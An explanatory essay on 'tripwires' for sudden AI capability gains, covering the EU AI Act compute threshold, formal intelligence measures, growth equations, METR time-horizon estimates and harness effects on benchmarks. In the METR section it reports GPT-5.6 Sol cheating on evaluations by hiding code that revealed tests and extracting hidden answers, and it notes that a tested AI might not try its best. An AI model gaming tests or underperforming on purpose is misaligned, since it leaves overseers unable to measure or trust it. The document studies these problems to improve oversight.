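The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or reasonably foreseeing that it will. It then has duties beyond those that apply to every developer of general-purpose models. The threshold is a tripwire in the looser sense, because crossing it starts a legal process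 but does not stop the training.

The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In July, a package of amendments delayed other parts of the Act but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site. The threshold had applied since August 2025, so it appears to have survived. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026.

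When dozens of ordinary products cross a threshold, each crossing is something like a false alarm. But the more worrying failure is that a trigger could miss a very capable model that stays below the threshold, and recent models show how that can happen.

### Why GPT-5 needed less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its new leading model. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern. It also reports that GPT-5 outperformed its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The compute comparison is an estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures for training compute.

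AI models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers shape what it does with that knowledge, for example by rewarding it for working through problems correctly. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly ten, though this depends on the benchmark. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million.

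GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern in which the models with the most training compute were often not the most capable. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which would come to a factor of about 56.

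It is also unclear which operations a limit should count. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it is hard to say whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

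Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. But a tripwire also has to work during exceptions like this one, when compute fell while ability rose.

### What a fixed cap buys

Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on compute. Researchers describe this in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the same 10²⁵ operations provide three times as much effective compute after one year and 27 times as much after three.

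Estimates of the yearly gain range from about three times to six times or more, depending on which benchmark researchers use and whether they include improvements in post-training. The gap between estimates grows quickly because the gains compound. The last column of the table shows how far a regulator would have to lower the cap after three years to keep effective compute where it started.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Equivalent cap after 3 years |
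|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ operations |
| 6 times | 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²² operations |

The European threshold is roughly three years old. A regulator who assumed the lower rate when the higher one was correct would set the new cap eight times too high. Lowering the cap also brings in many more models, most of them harmless, so the regulator would catch efficient models but also raise many false alarms.

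Progress doesn't arrive at a steady yearly rate. The post-training methods that Epoch AI describes produced a gain of about tenfold. At a rate of threefold a year, that is about two years of progress from one family of techniques.

A limit on training compute does not catch improvements to the harness, because they involve no training. Liu and colleagues built a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that learns from comparisons. For example, when an agent fails a task, the system studies how a different version handled it. They ran it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, and its score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3% without any further training of the model. That is above the score they report for GPT-5. The result covers only coding and is weak evidence of general ability, but it shows that a self-improving system can make large gains using a model that has already passed a compute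 check.

All of this assumes that people set the pace of discovery. If AI systems took over the search for better training methods and found them faster than people do, efficiency would grow faster than it ever has. A cap expected to be safe for three years might last only months, and it would weaken fastest during the surge it was supposed to prevent.

### Checking before training starts

A limit on compute still has one advantage over counters and tests, because people can apply it before the system exists. Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The developer knows this before training begins, and an inspector can check it from the number of chips and the length of the run. The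 European duty to notify the Commission when a developer can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold depends on such calculations.

The compute calculation doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions, and the future model can't affect it by hiding what it can do. The total is also the same whatever abilities the model turns out to learn, expected or not. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which planned training runs deserve closer attention. But the check applies only to planned runs, and a program can rewrite its own harness on an existing model without one.

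## Can intelligence be expressed as one number?

Counts of changes and totals of computing power are poor guides to what a system can do, so a better tripwire would measure ability itself. Several researchers have tried to define intelligence as a single quantity that applies to any machine. Such a number would be useful in a tripwire only if a developer could compute it for a real system and it rose clearly during a dangerous surge.

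### Reward in every environment

The best-known definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compare definitions by psychologists and conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information from an environment, such as a game, and acts in it. The environment also gives the agent a reward that shows how well it is doing. In one example, the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time, but a good agent would change its guess if they turned out to be biased.

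Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent under test |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
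| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |

Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its total reward over all environments, with simple environments counting most. The environments can't all count equally because there are infinitely many of them and the total must be finite. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

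Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program for each environment. A tester who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500. To rule out a shorter program, the tester would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition and say K can only be approximated.

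A more serious defect for a tripwire is that even a good approximation would barely change during the growth that a tripwire is most meant to catch. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) objects that the formula gives the least weight to environments with long programs, which are usually the hardest. An environment with a 40-bit program has a weight of about one trillionth, so an AI that went from complete failure to perfection there would gain only about a trillionth of a point. It would gain over 300 million times as much by doing one percentage point better in an environment with a 5-bit program. A broad surge in ability would raise the reward in many complex environments at once, but Hibbard points out that beyond some level of complexity, all the remaining environments together have almost no weight.

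### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But each added bit halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

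Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. They consider AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which achieves the highest possible universal intelligence if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. They then switch the measure to a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on a single environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI now scores below 0.001, and any agent with a different first action scores above 0.999. They also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing at all, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

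Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short extra program. But the choice of standard machine would also be arbitrary, and the rule might exclude very little. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that needs only 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one can force AIXI to follow an arbitrary policy, as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.001.

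These theorems are about rigged reference machines, so they do not show that two ordinary machines would disagree about real AI systems. But some bias is unavoidable. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the measure needs some restriction on the reference machine to be unbiased. He also proved that every agent gets the same score in a finite version where no state ever repeats and all environments of the same size count equally, because agents cannot use the past to predict the future. A measure can separate good agents from bad ones only if somebody first decides which environments matter more.

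A developer could fix a reference machine, pick a sample of environments and test each new version of a system on them. That would be practical, but the result would be an ordinary test score that depends on those choices.

### Hitting a small target

In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures a system by the results it achieves. The tester ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then finds the share that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved. The system's optimization power, in bits, is the number of times the tester would have to halve the full list to get down to that share. Reaching the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and reaching the best 1 in 2,048 takes 11.

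The number depends on how the tester counts outcomes. Suppose a delivery firm has 1,024 possible routes and its program finds the best one, which scores 10 bits. Another tester might split each of the 1,023 worse routes into 1,000 outcomes, one for each way the van could be late. The program has now found the best of 1,023,001 outcomes, which scores nearly 20 bits, although neither the program nor the route has changed.

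The measure works reasonably well on a narrow problem with an agreed list of outcomes, although a program that already finds the best one can't score any higher. It works badly for a system that acts in the world at large, where nobody can list the outcomes and the tester may not know what the system prefers. Estimating the share by sampling also takes more samples as results improve. For a 40-bit result, a tester would need about a trillion random outcomes to expect even one as good.

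### Outguessing an opponent

Hibbard's own measure gives more credit for harder environments. It uses a game in which two programs each choose 0 or 1 at the same time in every round. The agent under test, called the predictor, wins a round if the digits match, and the environment, called the evader, wins if they differ. The agent masters an evader if, from some round on, it predicts every digit correctly.

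In one version, Hibbard ranks evaders by how many internal states they have, which limits how much they can remember. An evader with one state can follow only one of four rules: always play 0, always play 1, repeat the agent's last digit, or play the opposite of it. An agent that masters all four of these evaders reaches level 1. An agent's intelligence is the highest level n at which it masters every evader with n or fewer states. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needs fewer rounds ranks higher.

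This is attractive for a tripwire because the scale has no top, every round is trivial to mark, and a gain on hard opponents raises the level. But the number of possible opponents grows very quickly with the number of states. Evaders with five states have ten billion possible rule tables, and those with ten states have about 10²⁶. Many of the ten-state tables are duplicates with the states renamed, but removing the duplicates still leaves more than 10¹⁹, far too many to play.

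A program can also do well at the game by brute force. To prove that agents exist at every level, Hibbard describes a program that simulates all the evaders up to a certain size, drops each one that makes a wrong prediction, and copies the first that remains. With enough memory, it could reach any level without being able to do anything else. An AI could also become much better at biology or persuasion without playing the game any better.

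In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) accept that the game measures general intelligence only approximately. They suggest ordering an advanced AI to play as the predictor and cutting off its other inputs. This assumes that the AI obeys and does its best.

They also prove that nobody can compute the level in Hibbard's other version, which ranks evaders by how fast their running time grows as the game goes on. Their proof uses an agent that plays badly until some unrelated program finishes, and very well after that. To know the agent's level, a tester would have to know whether that program will ever finish, and no general method can determine this. The example is artificial, but it resembles the late gains that are a concern for tripwires, because nobody could tell from the agent's past games what it will do later.

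### When ordinary numbers run out

Alexander and Hibbard argue that the level numbers in this second version are somewhat arbitrary. The numbers come from a list of functions, each of which limits the evader's running time. Hibbard had suggested starting the list with a hundred constant limits, followed by a hundred that rise in proportion to the number of rounds. Going from level 99 to level 100 then raises the limit from 99 steps to 100, while going from level 100 to level 101 replaces a fixed limit with one that grows forever. The second gain is far larger, though both count as one level.

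No other numerical scale would remove every difficulty. Alexander and Hibbard show that no scale of ordinary numbers can both have no top and always give a faster-growing function a higher number. If such a scale existed, there would be functions with numbers above 1, above 2, above 3, and so on. One can combine these into a function that eventually outgrows them all. Its number would have to be higher than every whole number, and no ordinary number is.

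They suggest that the intelligence of advanced AI might have the same property, and explore number systems that contain infinite values. The choice of scale matters there too. One of their scales gives running times of n² and n³ quite different levels, while another puts both between level 1 and level 2.

The theorem is less of a problem for tripwires than the unequal steps are. A tripwire has to act at some finite limit, so it doesn't need a scale that covers every possible mind. But the unequal steps affect any rule about how fast the level may rise.

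A developer might avoid numbers by asking only whether each new version is better than the last. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) takes this approach, treating the comparison of two agents as an election in which the environments are the voters. Simple majority voting can produce cycles. Suppose version A beats version B on two tests out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A system that changed from C to B to A and back to C would win every comparison with its predecessor and end up where it began. Some voting rules prevent this even with infinitely many voters, but as Alexander and Hibbard explain, logicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly.

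### The speed of learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that all skill scores share a basic fault, because a developer can raise a system's skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A program that has played millions of chess games may play brilliantly yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Tasks that differ more from what the system already knows count for more.

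A test of learning speed could detect some growth that an ordinary test misses. In the *Hyperagents* experiment, for example, it would have revealed the benefit of earlier practice, which the first scores did not show.

Chollet's full formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, because it also uses the lengths of shortest programs. A tester would also have to estimate how much a system knew beforehand, which is very hard for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet designed a set of puzzles as a practical test of his idea.

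A tripwire that measured only efficiency would also miss a system that learns inefficiently but quickly enough to be dangerous. Suppose one system needs 10 attempts to learn a new task and another needs 10,000, but the second can make 10,000 attempts in an hour. By Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent, yet the second could still learn a dangerous skill in that time.

### The problem of units

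Even if everyone agrees on which of two systems is more intelligent, the choice of scale can change whether progress looks explosive or steady. Suppose a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive weeks, which looks explosive. If the developer records the base-2 logarithm of the score instead, the same results become 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks steady. Both scales put the four results in the same order, and nothing about intelligence makes either scale the correct one. Doubling has a clear meaning for length because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but two copies of an AI do not add up to one that is twice as intelligent.

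Real scores have the same ambiguity. If a system gets 90% of its tasks right, then 95%, then 97.5%, its gains shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5. But the average number of tasks per mistake goes from 10 to 20 to 40, so on that scale its gains are growing.

Changing the scale of an intelligence score can change whether a tripwire fires if its threshold is on the rate of improvement, but not if it is on the level. If a system's weekly scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, they become 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A level threshold of 8 becomes 3 on the logarithmic scale, and the system reaches both at the same moment. A tripwire that fires when the score rises by 3 or more in a week fires in the third week on the original scale, where the gains are 1, 2 and 4. It never fires on the logarithmic scale, where the gain is 1 each week.

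A developer who changes the scale can translate the rule to match, so that "fire if the score doubles in a week" becomes "fire if the base-2 logarithm of the score rises by 1 in a week". But somebody still has to explain, without relying on the choice of scale, why going from 1 to 2 is as alarming as going from 4 to 8. One kind of speed limit avoids this problem by measuring the time between two named levels. For example, a tripwire might fire if a system passes a beginner's test and an expert's test in the same month. This works on any scale, though choosing the tests then becomes the difficult part.

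### The growth equation

Writers on intelligence explosions often describe growth with the equation dI/dt = cI^p, where I is intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c sets the pace. The exponent p describes how strongly present intelligence speeds up further growth. If p is 0, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and intelligence starting at I₀ reaches infinity after a finite time, I₀^(1−p) / (c(p − 1)). Real growth would stop following the equation before then, but the equation captures the idea of runaway growth.

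The three cases look alike at first. Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per month. After five months, I is 1.5 if p is 0, 1.65 if p is 1, and 2.0 if p is 2. After nine months the values are 1.9, 2.46 and 10, and a month later the third is infinite. A tripwire meant to distinguish these curves would have little evidence to use until late in the process.

The value of p also depends on the unit of I. The table shows the same four weeks on three scales. The third scale is 10 divided by 10 minus the logarithm, or 10 / (10 − logarithm), which preserves the order of scores below 1,024.

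| Week | Original score | Logarithm | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Value of p | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| If the trend continues | Doubles every week | Rises by 1 every week | Infinite in week 10 |

The third scale reaches "infinity" in the same week that the original score reaches 1,024. The question of whether this system is heading for a runaway therefore has no answer until someone justifies using a particular scale.

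### A proposed test for runaway growth

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose using the growth equation as a practical test for runaway growth. They would estimate p from a running record of benchmark results and treat good evidence that p is above 1 as a warning. They also recommend controls, including automatic shutdown when a system crosses a threshold.

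Their unit of I comes from a fixed set of benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divide the system's error by the lowest error they think is achievable, and they take a weighted geometric mean of these ratios. I rises by one unit when that mean falls to about 37% of its previous value. They set I to zero on a chosen reference date.

This unit has a ceiling. If the average error on the reference date is four times the lowest achievable error, I can never rise above 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. But Jafari and colleagues' main theorem about p describes a quantity that goes to infinity, and this one can't. If the minimum is only a cautious guess and the error keeps falling to zero, I does become infinite, but this only means that the system no longer makes mistakes on a fixed set of tests. Jafari and colleagues also count an infinite growth rate at a finite level as a singularity. That could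 still happen below the ceiling, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The claim that p stays the same under any order-preserving rescaling of the individual errors can't be right in general. Such a rescaling can turn a history of 1, 2, 4, 8 into 0, 1, 2, 3, which lowers p from 1 to 0.

Even the reference date affects the estimate. Suppose I is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive weeks, so that p is 1. Moving the reference date back to a time when the system was 10 units lower changes these values to 11, 12, 14 and 18. The growth rates are unchanged, but the last value is now only about 1.6 times the first instead of 8 times, so the estimate of p from the first week to the last rises from 1 to about 4.2. The test would indicate runaway growth in a system whose growth is only exponential.

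The test may also be slow. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for how many measurements it needs. Suppose the measured growth rates scatter by about 50%, and the level of I varies by about 20% during the period. The developer would then need about 155 independent measurements to have an 80% chance of detecting a p of 1.5, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting them at one a week would take about three years.

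Jafari and colleagues list the choice of capability metric as a limitation, and propose checking whether two separate sets of benchmarks give similar values of p. This guards against an unlucky choice of tests, but the two sets could agree and still share an arbitrary unit. The framework also uses limits on electrical power and data transfer, which have well-defined units. But turning these into a limit on intelligence requires knowing how much capability a given amount of computation can add, and that figure depends on the unit of capability.

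### Testing a mind above the tester's level

Roman Yampolskiy and Alexey Turchin, who write about the risks of advanced AI, have raised the problem of testing a mind more intelligent than the tester. If people write both the questions and the answers, a system that gets everything right can't score any higher, even if it becomes more intelligent. If the questions are open-ended, the tester may not recognise a better answer, just as a weak chess player usually can't tell which of two grandmasters' moves is stronger.

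The usual reply is that many solutions are easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A tester who starts from the answer can also set problems they could not have solved. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody is known to have a practical way of recovering them from the product. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no person could have found it. In games, including Hibbard's, a spectator who would lose to both players can still see who won.

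This reply works for abilities with clear answers, but a gain in factoring or chess may be weak evidence of a gain in the abilities people fear most. Nobody can quickly check whether a ten-year business strategy is brilliant or whether a persuasive argument is sound, and a computer program can pass every test its buyer thinks of and still contain a hidden flaw. Failure is also weaker evidence than success, because a correct factorisation proves that the system can factor the number, while a wrong answer may only mean that it didn't try.

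A tripwire can avoid part of the problem if its threshold is at or below human level. People can write and mark the test questions, and the tripwire only has to detect that the system has passed the threshold, not by how much. But if the developers let the system continue past that point, as Yudkowsky's controlled ascent would eventually require, they would face the full problem again, because they would need to know how fast its intelligence was still growing.

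## How well do current AI tests register a sudden gain?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress in 2026, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A developer could set a tripwire to halt any system whose horizon passed, say, 16 hours. Whether that tripwire would have worked on the models of 2026 depends on how METR estimates the horizon.

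### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

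Suppose an AI completes half of all four-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall to a third each time the length doubles. It then has a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task, 75% for a two-hour task, 25% for an eight-hour task and 10% for a 16-hour task. Its 50% horizon is four hours, and its 80% horizon is about an hour and 40 minutes.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system well below a tripwire's limit may therefore already be reliable at a particular long task, including a dangerous one.

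*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

### One model, three readings

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

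| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tripwire at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Silent |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fires |

Counting the attempts as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes gives too high a figure if it couldn't. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which raises the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Even under the usual rule, the interval includes 16 hours.

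The usual rule has a further drawback for a tripwire because it lowers a model's score for finding and exploiting a flaw in its test environment, an ability that matters for safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A tripwire that compared each new model with the best earlier one would have registered no gain.

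METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary release but would not help much with a surge. The long-term trend can show that a sudden gain is unlikely, but a tripwire is meant to detect one that happens anyway.

### Too few long tasks

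METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so 16 hours is about the highest limit a tripwire could use. The enlarged collection METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates.

When a model solves nearly every task, it fails too rarely to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported in April that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

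In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he thinks the problem comes from requiring too low a success rate. He points out that METR's tasks have plenty of room left if a model must succeed 80% of the time. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was only about four hours, well within the range that METR can measure, so a tripwire could use that figure for some time yet. But a low success rate may be enough for a dangerous task that an AI can attempt repeatedly. With a 50% chance on each of five independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

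The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timed workers as a group were unusually fast or slow by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from 4.9 to 26 hours. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress.

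The doubling time was much steadier, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change it. A trigger based on the growth rate would therefore be less exposed to such errors than one based on the level, but it would treat equal multiples as equal gains, which they may not be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger based on the growth rate could fire while a model's horizon was rising through this easier range, then fail to fire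 during a larger gain later.

### How long a change of pace stays hidden

A rate also takes time to measure. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months and begins to double every two. After two months it is only 1.4 times as high as the old trend predicts. The upper end of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.5 times the estimate, and the horizon would take more than seven months to exceed the old trend by that factor. Testing several models in the meantime would shorten the wait, but not to days.

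A speed-up in AI development at Anthropic took about a year to become public. On 5 November 2026, METR released a study of the company, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports METR's estimate that the company's internal index of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

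Anthropic had its own scores throughout, so it could have noticed sooner. Outsiders still can't check the result properly, because the company had METR redact the most important evidence. The cause is also in dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A tripwire can fire whatever the cause, but the people deciding whether to restart would want to know it.

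A single evaluation also takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs behind a time horizon should take about a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because several people review runs that may involve cheating. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. This delay matters little when time horizons double every four months, but it would make the test useless against a surge that lasted hours.

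### The same model in two harnesses

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by rewriting its harness while its language model stayed fixed. ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large this effect is in one of the strongest models. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

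In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning setting.

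| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A test score depends on the harness as well as the model. With no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than in its best Standard run. A tripwire set at 90% would have fired on every Provider Adapter result in the table and on none of the Standard results. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

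Comparing scores from different harnesses can also create a false jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered for the older model. The two settings were again keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

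Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims an even larger effect, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in its harness compared with an official 30.16%. The company is describing its own product and doesn't say which set of games it used. If the claim is roughly right, a model that passed its official test with a moderate score could become far more capable as soon as someone else connected it to better software.

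A developer therefore needs two kinds of test. One uses a fixed harness to show whether the model itself has improved. The other uses the best available harness to show what the model can do now, which is a better indication of the danger. The developer has to repeat the second test whenever someone builds a better harness, even if the model hasn't changed.

The fixed-harness test did register a sudden gain in this case. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose from there to 62.7% within a year, with each newer OpenAI model ahead of the last. ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" but stresses that games with fixed rules and goals are much simpler than the real world. A shutdown trigger based on this score would have fired for a model that its testers also considered a real advance.

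### Tests that fill up and tests that contain mistakes

A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room to register the next gain. ARC Prize can still measure improvement by counting how many actions a model needs. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels, and a later model might use fewer still. Most tests don't have a second measure like this.

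FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI scores can approach the maximum on a hard test. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. A tripwire based on this test would have had about 95 points in which to register a gain at launch, but a model ten times as good at mathematics could now score only a few points more.

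FrontierMath needed a corrected version because 42% of its problems contained errors. A wrong answer key lowers the highest score a model can reach, because correct solutions to the affected problems get no credit. Fixing the key then produces a false jump, since scores rise even though the model hasn't changed.

Near the top of the scale on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a higher score may reflect better memory instead of better programming. The benchmark consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 tasks or 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training, and a model that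 remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail.

### When steady progress looks like a jump

Some jumps come from how a test combines its results. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes the task 60.5% of the time. The table shows what happens if the AI's error rate halves every month.

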